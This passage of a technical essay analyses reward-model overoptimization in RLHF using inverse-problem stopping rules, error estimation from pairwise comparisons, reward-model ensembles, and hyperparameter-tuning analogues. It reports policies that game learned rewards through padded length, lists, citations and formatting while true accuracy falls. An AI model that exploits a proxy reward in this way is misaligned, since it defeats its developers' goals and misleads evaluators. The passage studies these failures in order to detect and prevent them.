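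For example, if ‖θ‖² = 1, Dσ² = 1 and β = 0.1, and we replace ‖θ̂‖² and θ·θ̂ by their expected values, 2 and 1, the net true value is t − 0.1t², which peaks at 2.5 when t = 5. The penalized learned reward is highest at t = 10, where the net true value is zero.

For the discrepancy principle, the remaining gain in the penalized learned reward is

‖θ̂‖²(1 − βt)²/(2β) = 10(1 − 0.1t)²,

and noise alone would produce Dσ²/(2β) = 5. The gain falls to this level at t ≈ 2.9, where the net true value is about 2.07. The rule stops too soon but still gets 83% of the best value. The next table repeats this illustrative calculation for less and more noise.

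| Dσ² | Best stop | Net value there | Discrepancy stop | Net value there | Net value at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8 | 4.00 | 5.5 | 3.62 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.50 | 2.9 | 2.07 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.1 | 0.78 | −15 |

With little noise, the discrepancy principle does slightly worse than optimizing fully, but with a lot of noise it prevents a very large loss. In this model it is only worth using if Dσ² is more than a third of ‖θ‖². It stops too early, as it does for Landweber iteration with random noise, because the threshold Dδ² doesn't account for the noise that the iterate has already fitted. The bias-corrected residual of Blanchard and colleagues does account for it, and would stop at exactly the best point, t = 5, when Dσ² = 1. The exact match is a coincidence that occurs because signal and noise are equally strong in this case.

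The sampling error is small when there are many features. With D = 100 and Dσ² = 1, the computed stopping point typically differs from the best one by about 0.9, which loses about 0.08 of the 2.5. With D = 10,000, the difference is about 0.09.

Stopping at t = 5 gives the same policy as halving the learned reward and then optimizing it fully. Halving would be the right Bayesian correction if the true weights were drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/D, because the best guess of θ given θ̂, the posterior mean, would then be θ̂/2. Aouad and colleagues use a posterior mean as the proxy in their proofs. Its average under any policy equals the expected true reward, as long as the policy is chosen without other information about the true rewards. Optimizing it further therefore can't reduce the expected true reward. In this example, stopping early corrects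 for learned weights that are too large.

### What carries over to other rewards

Part of this structure survives without normal features or linear rewards. Let π̂ be the policy that maximizes the learned reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. For any policy π, the gain still available is exactly

β · KL(π, π̂),

where KL(π, π̂) is the divergence of π from π̂. This follows from substituting the formula for the tilted policy. The same identity holds for the true reward, so the true loss is β times the divergence of π from the policy that is truly best. These two quantities take the place of half the squared residual and half the squared prediction error.

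The proofs of the stopping rules don't carry over so easily, because they expand squared distances into inner products and KL divergence isn't a squared distance. The remaining gain is also hard to compute, because it depends on the maximum of the penalized learned reward, which is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r̂/β) under the reference policy. In the example with normal features, this average is dominated by responses that the reference policy produces with a probability of about e⁻¹⁰⁰, which ordinary sampling would never find in practice.

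### Errors that grow away from the reference policy

Independent errors don't produce a peak in the true reward, so another kind of error must be responsible when it falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall to how the reward model scores responses unlike those in its training data. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the model may learn to reward length in general, and optimization will then produce answers so long that extra length no longer helps.

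A one-feature calculation shows how this leads to a peak. Let φ be the length of a response, scaled so that it is standard normal under the reference policy. The learned reward is φ and the true reward is φ − 0.1(φ² − 1), so length helps only up to a point. Tilting moves the average length to t, and the average true reward is

t − 0.1t².

The curve is the same as in the previous example. It peaks at 2.5 when t = 5 and is zero at t = 10. But this example has no KL penalty and no random error in the weights. The covariance between the two rewards is 1 − 0.2t, which reaches zero at t = 5.

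The correlation between the two rewards is 0.99 under the reference policy, so someone who checked the learned reward on ordinary responses would find almost nothing wrong with it. If they therefore took σ to be near zero and used the formula from the previous example, they would optimize all the way to 1/β, however large that was. The two examples have identical curves, but a noise level gives the right stopping point only in the previous one.

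*Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes such a breakdown in a traffic simulation. The reward correlated with the true objective during normal driving. But the optimized policy made cars on the on-ramps stop indefinitely, which human drivers hardly ever do, and the correlation no longer held in those situations.

In *Lecture 9*, Lambert lists three sources of error, following a 2023 talk by John Schulman. The reward model may be unable to represent people's preferences, it may overfit its training set, and the policy may train too hard against it. Random noise in the weights corresponds most closely to overfitting. This error should shrink as developers collect more comparisons, but a model that can't represent the preferences will still be wrong.

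### The curves that Gao and colleagues measured

Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model that had 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and optimized a policy against each. They used both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning (RL), which repeatedly adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

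They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. One formula fitted the best-of-n results and another the RL results, each with positive constants α and β that depended on the reward model. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty above. Setting each formula's derivative to zero gives its peak. The remaining rows of the table also follow from the formulas and don't depend on α or β.

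| | Best-of-n | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β ln d) |
| Value of d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Height of the peak | α²/(4β) | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
| Share of the peak at half its KL | 91% | 95% |
| Share of the peak at twice its KL | 83% | 92% |
| Share of the peak at four times its KL | 0% | 61% |

If these formulas are right, a stopping rule doesn't have to be very precise. Missing the peak by a factor of two in KL divergence loses at most 17% of the gain. In best-of-n sampling, doubling the KL from its value at n = 100 means raising n to about 3,750. In RL without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that the KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so taking about 41% more steps doubles it.

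Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. This formula has the same form as the true reward in the length example, which is d(√2 − 0.2d). The RL formula has less theoretical support. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, which can't be right, but they kept the formula because the alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed another constant.

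Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. Policy size made little difference to where the gold score peaked, which was at almost the same KL for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty in RL had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. The penalty made the run settle at a smaller KL distance but didn't improve the gold score at a given distance. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

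The KL at the peak also depends on the optimization method. RL used much more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and its peak was higher. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the learned reward instead.

These measurements depend on the gold model, which limits what they can show. In a later version of the paper, Gao and colleagues say that the method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably grows as the learned reward model approaches the gold model in size. The method also leaves out any difference between the labels and what people want.

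*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the RL formula to methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. GPT-4 served as the judge. The formula fitted well, but a quadratic function of d, the best-of-n shape, had a similar error, so the data don't distinguish between them. The two formulas nevertheless imply quite different losses far beyond the peak.

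### More recent measurements

Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and sampled up to n = 8,192 responses for each of 128 test prompts, which allows a KL of about 8. For each reward model, they recorded the highest gold score over all n. With the smallest reward model, a constant plus a multiple of √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, and a formula with ln M explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain for that model. For the two larger models, √(ln M) fit better when the labels had no noise. Under either formula, the peak rises slowly with more data. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40%.

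In the theory behind this formula, the gain stops growing because only some responses have labels, not because of systematic error. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and nothing is known about the rest, so a policy can do no better than pick the best labeled response. The expected maximum of 2M normal variables grows like √(2 ln 2M), and more optimization brings no gain beyond that level.

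Khalaf and colleagues used 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts and trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. With some of these models, the gold score rose and then fell. When a model disagreed with the gold score throughout, the best policy was the reference policy itself, so the right stopping time was zero. In a separate test, they made the learned reward wrong only for the 5% of responses with the highest scores. From about n = 50, a well-chosen soft best-of-n still gave a true reward 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n. An error in a small part of the reward can therefore matter early, because optimization favors the responses with the highest scores.

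The KL at which quality starts to fall varies a lot between models. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) studied a form of RL that rewards the policy for staying random, without a penalty for leaving the reference policy. A model with 2.8 billion parameters overoptimized severely at KL values similar to those that models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters reached without immediately collapsing. A KL limit copied from one model to another would therefore be unreliable, even though Gao and colleagues found agreement between the two policy sizes they tested.

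The decline can also begin almost at once. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), which trained a model for legal reasoning, three early checkpoints gave these results:

| Training step | KL | Learned or proxy reward | Accuracy on 84 held-out examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

With 84 examples, each accuracy has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the first drop could be chance. By the end of the run, after 476 steps, accuracy on a larger set of 320 examples had fallen by 43 points, and the answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. If there was a peak at all, it came in the first few percent of the run. The KL values are much smaller than those of Gao and colleagues, but they may be averages per token, which are common in training logs. If so, the KL for a whole response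 would be much larger.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a run in which the share of exactly correct answers to held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9% while the training reward rose to about 0.50. The model had learned to earn points for searching often, citing sources and using the right format, none of which required a correct answer. Allowing longer responses didn't help, because the problem was how the reward combined these components. A stopping rule that measured only the random error from fitting a reward to limited data could estimate near-zero noise for such components and let the run continue.

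## Can the error of a learned reward be estimated well enough?

The examples in the previous section used a known noise level, but in practice developers would have to estimate it. A learned reward can be wrong in several ways. Sampling error arises because annotators make a limited number of comparisons and don't always choose consistently. Shared error is a mistake common to all the judgements, or to all the reward models fitted to them, such as a bias towards long answers. Extrapolation error grows as the policy moves towards responses unlike those in the training data. Sampling error is the closest to the noise in an inverse problem, and developers can estimate it from the comparisons themselves.

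### Sampling error in pairwise comparisons

Most reward models assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which an annotator prefers response A to response B with probability

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))),

where r_A and r_B are the true rewards. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%. Suppose the reward is θ·φ, a weighted sum of features, and consider n comparisons in which A and B differ by one unit in a single feature. If A wins a share p̂ of them, the estimated weight is the log-odds ln(p̂/(1 − p̂)). The variance of p̂ is p(1 − p)/n, and the log-odds changes 1/(p(1 − p)) times as fast as p̂, so the variance of the weight is about

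1/(n · p(1 − p)).

When the comparisons are close to even, this is 4/n.

With many features, let zᵢ be the difference between the feature vectors in the i-th comparison. The covariance matrix of the fitted weights is then approximately

C = [Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) zᵢzᵢᵀ]⁻¹.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply this formula to the last layer of a neural reward model, which outputs a weighted sum of the features from the earlier layers. For a given policy, let Δ be its average feature vector minus that of the reference policy. The policy's estimated gain in reward is θ̂·Δ, with a standard error of √(ΔᵀCΔ).

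For example, suppose annotators make 1,000 near-even comparisons in each of 100 perpendicular directions, and the two responses in each comparison differ by one unit in that direction alone. Each weight then has a variance of 0.004 and a standard error of about 0.063. The squared length of the whole error vector, which was Dσ² in the previous section, averages 100 · 0.004 = 0.4.

If the true weight vector θ also has a squared length of 0.4, a typical true weight is 0.063 as well. A weight of this size makes the better response win about 516 of 1,000 comparisons, while chance alone moves the count by about 16. The squared length of the learned vector θ̂ averages 0.8, so if the policy moves along θ̂, half of the gain in learned reward is noise.

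The standard error doesn't show this. If the features are standard normal under the reference policy, a move of length 4 has a KL divergence of 8, and its estimated gain has a standard error of 0.25. A move of that length along θ̂ raises the learned reward by about 3.58 but the true reward by only about 1.79, an error of about seven standard errors. The standard error formula is valid for a policy chosen independently of the comparisons, but the optimizer chose this direction partly because of the errors in them. A bound that holds for all directions at once has to allow for about √D standard errors, which is 10 here. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) likewise stresses that the error that matters is the one at the responses the optimizer selects, which can be large even when the average error is small.

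The example needs 100,000 comparisons because each one tests a single direction. Two random responses from the reference policy differ in all 100 features at once. If comparisons between such responses were also close to even, about 500 would give the same total noise, although the formula is only rough with so few comparisons per weight. LLaMA 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, has 4,096 last-layer features, according to Liu, Shi and Sun. Under the same assumptions, about 20,000 comparisons would keep the total noise at 0.4 for that many features. Developers can collect that many comparisons, so sampling error needn't be the main obstacle.

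That calculation assumes that all features vary equally, but real comparisons may hardly vary in some directions. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that the error of the fitted weights shrinks roughly like √(D/n) in a norm that weights each direction by how much the comparisons vary in it. The error in this norm corresponds to the prediction error in an inverse problem. The error in a policy's estimated gain depends on the error of the weights in the direction of Δ, so it corresponds to the reconstruction error. The weight for a direction with only 10 comparisons has a standard error of 0.63, ten times that for a direction with 1,000, but adds very little to the error in their norm.

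They also construct a case with four possible responses where the policy that maximizes the fitted reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, no matter how many comparisons the annotators make. This happens because the fitted reward can greatly overrate responses that appear in few comparisons.

Developers can reduce this problem by choosing what to compare. *PILAF* (2025) proposes a sampling scheme that matches the covariance of the fitted weights to the curvature of the policy's objective, so that the weights are most accurate where errors would lower the objective most. The loss from optimizing the learned reward then follows a chi-square distribution, whatever the true reward is. The squared norm of independent normal noise has the same distribution, up to scale, so the comparisons would produce the kind of noise the threshold Dδ² was designed for. The result requires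 a large sample and a reward model that can represent the true reward exactly.

### What disagreement between annotators reveals

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) reports that human annotators typically agree on 60% to 75% of comparisons. If all annotators have the same probability p of preferring the first response in a given comparison, two of them disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The average of p(1 − p) over comparisons is therefore half the disagreement rate, or between 0.125 and 0.2. It would be 0.25 if every comparison were even (p = 1/2), so on average a comparison carries 50% to 80% as much information about the weights as an even one with the same feature difference.

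However, the agreement rate doesn't separate noise from real differences of opinion. Suppose two annotators agree 75% of the time about a pair of responses. Each person might pick A with a probability of 85%, or 85% of people might always pick A and the rest always pick B. Asking the same people again would distinguish these cases, because they would agree with their earlier choices 75% of the time in the first case and every time in the second.

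The difference affects the noise level when each annotator judges many pairs. In the example with 1,000 comparisons per direction, suppose that 40 people judge 25 pairs each, and that their personal weights vary with a standard deviation of 0.4. This adds about 0.4²/40 = 0.004 to the variance of each fitted weight, doubling it. A formula that treats all 1,000 comparisons as independent would give only half the correct variance, and more comparisons from the same 40 people would not reduce the other half. According to the analysis of random noise, a threshold for D = 100 tolerates an error of only about 10% in the variance. Developers would therefore have to estimate the variation between people too, for example by repeatedly fitting the reward to random samples of annotators instead of comparisons.

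*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) estimates the reward's parameters together with parameters describing the annotators, and derives confidence intervals for the learned reward that account for differences between annotators. As the number of comparisons grows, the estimates approach a normal distribution, as in the simpler formula above.

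Even a perfect estimate may not be what the developers want. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes each annotator as having their own implicit reward, while the fitted reward approximates the preference probabilities of the whole population. If 85% of people always prefer A to B, the fitted reward for A is about 1.8 higher than for B. That difference reflects how many people prefer A, not how much better they think it is. Liu, Shi and Sun regard the choice of target as the central statistical problem. The target could be the average preference, the preferences of a subgroup or a personal reward for each user. PRISM, a dataset they recommend for studying this, covers 1,500 participants from 75 countries and records information about each one. If developers choose the wrong target, no confidence interval for the population's preferences will account for the resulting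 error.

### Ensembles and Bayesian reward models

A deep reward model has no simple covariance formula for all of its parameters. A common substitute is to train several reward models for the same purpose, called an ensemble, and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty.

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on identical data, varying only the random starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. They used all the data for every model because training on less of it gives less accurate models. If the models were linear with a unique best fit, all five would end up with the same weights and show no disagreement, even if the sampling error was large. Neural reward models can reach different solutions from the same data, but their spread still isn't a direct estimate of the sampling error. Estimating that error directly would require new comparisons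 or resampling of the existing ones.

They repeated the experiment of Gao and colleagues with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, a policy of 1.4 billion and reward models of up to 1.3 billion. The training set had 46,000 prompts, and in one version they reversed 25% of the labels. They compared three ways of combining the five scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

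With the 44-million-parameter reward models and best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, all three methods raised the final gold score compared with a single model, by about 30% with clean labels and up to 75% with noisy ones. The lowest score and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the first two methods reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with weight 0.01 prevented it with almost no loss of performance, whereas a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

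These results are encouraging, but randomly reversed labels are a mild kind of error. They weaken every preference without favoring any particular feature, and the remaining labels followed a gold model rather than people with common biases.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data for two of their three tasks and reached a less favorable conclusion. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each into five reward models, again with different seeds, for a total of 25 reward models per task and model size. These models were almost equally accurate on held-out data from the training distribution. For summaries of Reddit posts, the accuracy of the models with 3 billion parameters averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models built on different pretraining runs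 each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time, for both summaries and helpful dialogue. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement further.

So the spread contains information about extrapolation error. Ensembles whose members differ in pretraining have a larger spread, and they also worked better. On the Reddit task, best-of-n sampling with a pretraining ensemble beat the starting policy 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble that varied only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for an average single model. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a similar finding in its review of later variants, where ensembles with separate small adapters inside the network resisted reward hacking better than ensembles that varied only the final linear layer.

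Still, Eisenstein and colleagues found several errors that every member of the ensemble shared. After models were trained for helpfulness, about 50% of their answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. Models trained for factual accuracy produced short summaries with few numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. The ensemble members largely agreed in giving these responses high scores, so a penalty for disagreement couldn't prevent them.

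The spread among members can be much smaller than their error. Suppose each member's error has a standard deviation of 1 and the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.9. The typical spread is then √0.1 ≈ 0.32, about a third of the error. Averaging five members reduces the error only to 0.96, and even an unlimited number would leave it at 0.95. The developers see only the spread, so they can't calculate the correlation without checking the members against true rewards.

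Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier evidence that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples, but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimization moves the policy away from that data, where all the ensemble's members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. The researchers expect that other methods whose uncertainty doesn't depend on distance from the data, such as randomly switching off parts of a network, may have the same weakness.

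Bayesian models can do better in this respect. They start from a prior distribution for the weights and update it with the comparisons. Shen and colleagues note that with plenty of data, the updated covariance approaches the same matrix C, but the prior matters where data are scarce. With a prior variance of 1, a weight has a standard deviation of 0.063 after 1,000 near-even comparisons, 0.53 after ten and 1 after none, so the policy's gain becomes more uncertain when the policy moves in an untested direction.

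This works only if the features distinguish the new responses from the old ones. Eisenstein and colleagues object that analytical uncertainty sets for a fixed feature map account for the limited number of comparisons but not for errors in the representation that the model learned during pretraining. If the features don't encode the padding in a long answer, the Bayesian model will assign that answer low uncertainty, as it would an answer similar to its training data.

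Liu, Shi and Sun wrote in 2026 that valid inference is still largely an open problem when developers collect comparisons adaptively from people with different preferences. The available confidence intervals are most reliable when the set of responses is fixed and the model is correctly specified. Optimization violates at least the first condition.

### Repeated measurements

In inverse problems, repeated measurements offer a way around Bakushinskii's veto. Harrach, Jahn and Potthast (2018), in *Beyond the Bakushinskii veto*, consider n independent measurements of the same data, with an unknown noise distribution whose mean is zero. They average the measurements and estimate the noise level of the average as

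(sample standard deviation)/√n.

The discrepancy principle then uses this estimate. As n grows, the result converges in probability to the true solution at almost the best worst-case rate. The noise in a single measurement must have a finite average squared norm, which excludes idealized white noise with infinitely many coordinates. *Regularising linear inverse problems under unknown non-Gaussian white noise allowing repeated measurements* (2020), a later paper, addresses that case.

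Convergence in probability still allows very large errors in rare cases. Harrach and colleagues give an example in which the estimated noise level is much too low with a probability of at least 10⁻ⁿ. The iteration then runs so long that the squared error exceeds 100ⁿ/n², so the average squared error grows without limit as n increases. They prevent this with an emergency stop, which limits Landweber iteration to about n steps. A similar limit would make sense for a learned reward, where an occasional underestimate of the noise could also let a run continue far too long.

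The same approach can estimate the sampling error of a reward. Suppose two separate groups of annotators each provide 100,000 comparisons, as in the earlier example, and developers fit weights θ̂₁ and θ̂₂. Half the squared distance between the weights estimates the noise in one fit. It averages 0.4, with a relative standard error of about 14%. The inner product θ̂₁·θ̂₂ estimates the signal ‖θ‖², which is also 0.4, with a standard error of about 0.07. Neither estimate uses the Bradley–Terry variance formula, and the noise estimate includes variation between people because the groups don't overlap.

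However, it recovers the repeatable part of the judgements, including any bias the two groups share. If both groups overrate long answers, that bias contributes to the inner product and looks like signal. The equivalent mistake in an inverse problem would be a wrong operator, which Harrach and colleagues rule out by assuming that the operator is known.

The two-coordinate example shows the effect of a wrong singular value. Let the true solution be (1, 1) and the second singular value 0.1, but suppose the user believes it is 0.05. The average of the measurements approaches (1, 0.1), so the second coordinate of the iterate tends to 0.1/0.05 = 2 instead of 1. It passes the correct value after about 277 steps. With a moderate number of measurements, the discrepancy principle may stop near there by luck. With more measurements, the estimated noise level falls, so the rule allows less misfit and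 stops later. Better knowledge of the noise therefore makes the answer worse, and the error approaches 1.

### A tolerance that grows with distance

One approach is to trust the learned reward less as the policy moves away from the reference policy. Zhu and colleagues do this by subtracting a multiple of the standard error from the estimated gain. They measure Δ from a chosen reference point, for which they recommend the most common feature vector in the data. If the point is instead the reference policy's average, the deduction is zero there and grows in proportion to the distance from it. In theory this solves the problem of rarely compared responses. In their four-response case, the cautious policy's shortfall shrinks like 1/√n.

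In the previous section's example, with equal noise in every direction and a penalty β on KL divergence, the policy with the highest estimate after subtracting √D standard errors is the same one at which the discrepancy principle stops.

The method is more useful when some directions have far fewer comparisons than others. If one feature has 1,000 comparisons and another has ten, the deduction per unit of distance is ten times as large for the second. A KL penalty treats the two alike if both vary equally under the reference policy. The advantage disappears when the comparisons are themselves random pairs from the reference policy. For normal features and N such near-even comparisons, the standard error of the gain is about

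2√(KL/N),

so it depends on the policy only through its KL divergence. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), which uses a similar confidence set, notes that developers typically do build preference data from the responses of the starting model. A limit on KL divergence is then a reasonable way to control sampling error.

Errors in the form of the reward are harder to include in an error estimate. In the earlier length example, the learned reward rose by t when the average length increased by t standard deviations, while the true reward rose by t − 0.1t². With 100,000 comparisons between random pairs, the weight on length would have a standard error of about 0.007. At t = 10, the estimated gain would be 10 with a standard error of 0.07, but the true gain would be zero.

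Increasing the deduction doesn't help as long as it is proportional to distance. Suppose the estimated gain at distance t is t, and developers subtract ht from it. The cautious estimate rises forever if h is below 1, so the run never stops, and falls from the outset if h is above 1, so the run never starts. A deduction of 0.1t² would stop the run at t = 5, the best point, but developers would have to know both the shape and the size of the error. The generalized discrepancy principle similarly requires the user to supply a bound on the error in the operator.

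Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, bound the error of a fixed reward model by a constant plus L times the shift in the policy's distribution. This supports a growing tolerance, but a stopping rule would need values for the constant and L. They keep updating the reward model during training, using the policy's internal activations. In the bound, the updates reduce the constant but not the term that grows with the shift. This method raised the win rate on a standard dialogue test by 5.2% to 8.0% over ordinary training. The updates need no new human labels, because the reward model's own highest- and lowest-scoring responses serve as the preferred and rejected examples. A consistent error in its ranking would therefore enter the new training pairs.

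Sometimes the original comparisons are enough to estimate how the error grows. In the length example, developers could add squared length as a second feature. The standard error of its weight would be about 0.005, small enough to easily detect the true value of −0.1. But suppose longer answers are better up to four standard deviations above the average and worse only beyond that. Among the 200,000 responses in 100,000 random comparisons, about six would be that long. That is too few for any model fitted to those comparisons to estimate the reward there well. A tolerance large enough to cover every possibility would keep the policy from moving that far even if longer answers were still better there.

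## Which existing rules stop when the remaining gain is within the error?

For a quadratic reward, the discrepancy principle stops when the gain still available on the proxy is no larger than noise alone would produce. *Automatic Termination for Hyperparameter Optimization* (Makarova, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposes a similar rule for ending the search for a model's best settings, and *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proposes one for ending training on an imperfect reward. Neither paper mentions Morozov or inverse problems.

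### Tuning a model on validation error

Hyperparameters are settings that people choose before training a model, such as the number of trees in a random forest. To tune them, people train the model with many settings and keep those with the lowest error on held-out validation data. The validation error is a proxy for the real objective, the error on new data.

Write f(γ) for the expected error on new data with settings γ, and f̂(γ) for the validation error. Suppose the two differ by at most ε for every γ. Let γₜ be the best settings found so far, γ̂ the settings with the lowest possible validation error, and γ* those with the lowest true error. The true loss gap, f(γₜ) − f(γ*), is the sum of four differences:

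- f(γₜ) − f̂(γₜ), which is at most ε
- f̂(γₜ) − f̂(γ̂), the remaining proxy gap, which we can call r
- f̂(γ̂) − f̂(γ*), which is never positive because γ̂ minimizes f̂
- f̂(γ*) − f(γ*), which is at most ε

Adding them gives

true loss gap ≤ 2ε + r.

Makarova and colleagues note that this bound is tight without further assumptions. Reducing r from 10ε to ε lowers the bound from 12ε to 3ε, but reducing r to zero lowers it only to 2ε. They therefore suggest stopping when r is about as large as ε.

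Both quantities have to be estimated. For r, they use Bayesian optimization, a search method that fits a probabilistic model, usually a Gaussian process, to the validation errors observed so far. For any settings γ, tried or untried, the model gives a predicted error and a standard deviation. Adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the prediction gives an upper bound on f̂(γ), and subtracting it gives a lower bound. If these bounds are correct, r is at most

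r̄ = (lowest upper bound among the settings tried) − (lowest lower bound among all settings).

The estimate of ε comes from k-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into k equal parts, trains the model k times with a different part left out each time, and averages the k validation errors. If s² is the sample variance of those k errors, the variance of their average is approximately

(1/k + 1/(k − 1)) · s².

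The second term allows for the overlap between the k training sets. For k = 10, the variance is about 0.21s². The search stops when r̄ falls below the square root of this variance. If the ten errors have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, for example, the threshold is about 0.92 points.

This threshold differs from the ε of the proof, which has to bound the error at every possible setting. The standard deviation describes a typical error at one setting, and the largest of 200 independent normal errors is usually about three standard deviations. But much of the noise cancels when the search compares settings, as it does with any held-out data.

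### What the rule saved

Makarova and colleagues tuned two decision-tree methods, random forests and XGBoost, on 19 small datasets. Each full search had 200 trials. They compared their rule with simpler ones, such as stopping when the best validation error hasn't improved for some number of trials.

| Rule | Time saved, forests | Time saved, XGBoost | Rise in test error, forests | Rise in test error, XGBoost |
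|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance 0.21s² | 32% | 14% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Variance 0.5s² | 58% | 22% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| No improvement for 50 trials | 50% | 50% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| No improvement for 10 trials | 84% | 84% | 3.1% | 5.1% |

The rises are relative to the test error and averaged over the datasets. On average, stopping early saved some time but made the result slightly worse. In some runs it lowered the test error, which the researchers take as evidence that a long search can overfit the validation data. They illustrate this with a census dataset where validation and test error were poorly correlated among the best settings.

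They also checked the bound r̄ in 200 searches for good neural network settings, with a fixed tolerance in place of the cross-validation threshold. With a tolerance of 0.01, the rule stopped every search, but in 41 of them it stopped too early, with the true remaining gap still larger than the tolerance. With 0.0001, it stopped 112 searches, too early in 12 of those. Some failures are expected because they deliberately used narrower confidence bounds than the theory recommends. They fitted the model only to the better half of the trials. Fitting it to only the best fifth made r̄ more accurate in the median, but also made it fall below the true gap more often.

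Later rules express the same idea as a probability. *Stopping Bayesian Optimization with Probabilistic Regret Bounds* (Wilson, 2024) proposes stopping when the model gives a probability of at least 1 − δ that some solution is within a chosen tolerance of the optimum.

Wang, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Regret-Based (ε, δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization*, call the r̄ rule a heuristic without theoretical guarantees. They compared several rules on random functions drawn from a Gaussian process, counting a run as successful if it ended within 0.1 of the optimum. The r̄ rule succeeded in every run when they supplied the correct parameters of that process. When the search had to estimate the parameters, the rule succeeded in 88% of runs with two inputs but only 18% with six. With six inputs, it stopped after about ten evaluations on average, although getting within 0.1 of the optimum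 took 17 to 22. Wilson's rule succeeded in 18% to 20% of the six-input runs, while a rule that Wang and colleagues derived from a theoretical bound succeeded in 60% to 72% but needed roughly ten times as many evaluations.

With so few evaluations, the fitted model was probably overconfident in unexplored regions, as reward models can be on unfamiliar responses.

### How often tuning goes too far

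*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) measures how often a longer search ends with worse settings. It defines overtuning as the test error of the currently selected settings minus the lowest test error among all settings selected so far. Relative overtuning divides this by the largest improvement over the first settings tried. If the test error starts at 20%, falls to 15% and ends at 17%, the overtuning is 2 points and the relative overtuning is 0.4. A value of 1 means that the test error is back where it started.

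They analysed data from seven earlier studies, leaving out the 38.5% of runs where tuning had improved the test error by less than 0.001. About 60% of the remaining runs showed no overtuning, and about 10% had relative overtuning above 1. One study had almost no overtuning, while two others had some in more than half of their runs.

A difference between validation and test error doesn't by itself cause overtuning, just as a learned reward that is wrong by a constant does no harm.

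Schneider and colleagues also tested Makarova and colleagues' rule in searches of up to 250 trials with five-fold cross-validation. The effect was statistically significant but small. Where overtuning occurred, their regression implies that the rule reduced its relative size by about 24%. They suggest that stopping too early may prevent the search from finding better settings, and note that there is no unbiased estimate of the variance of cross-validation. Five-fold cross-validation also leaves less overtuning to prevent than a single held-out set.

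More careful measurement seems to have helped more. In a separate analysis of random searches, relative overtuning was about 39% smaller with five-fold cross-validation repeated five times than with a single held-out set. The two percentages come from different sets of runs, so they are only roughly comparable.

### Stopping because there is nothing left to gain

The bound 2ε + r is lowest when r is zero, so it gives no reason to expect harm from further optimization. It only shows that the benefit is limited, which matters if each trial takes a lot of resources. In inverse problems, the noise bound √k · δ increases with every step, so the theory can justify stopping even when computation is unlimited.

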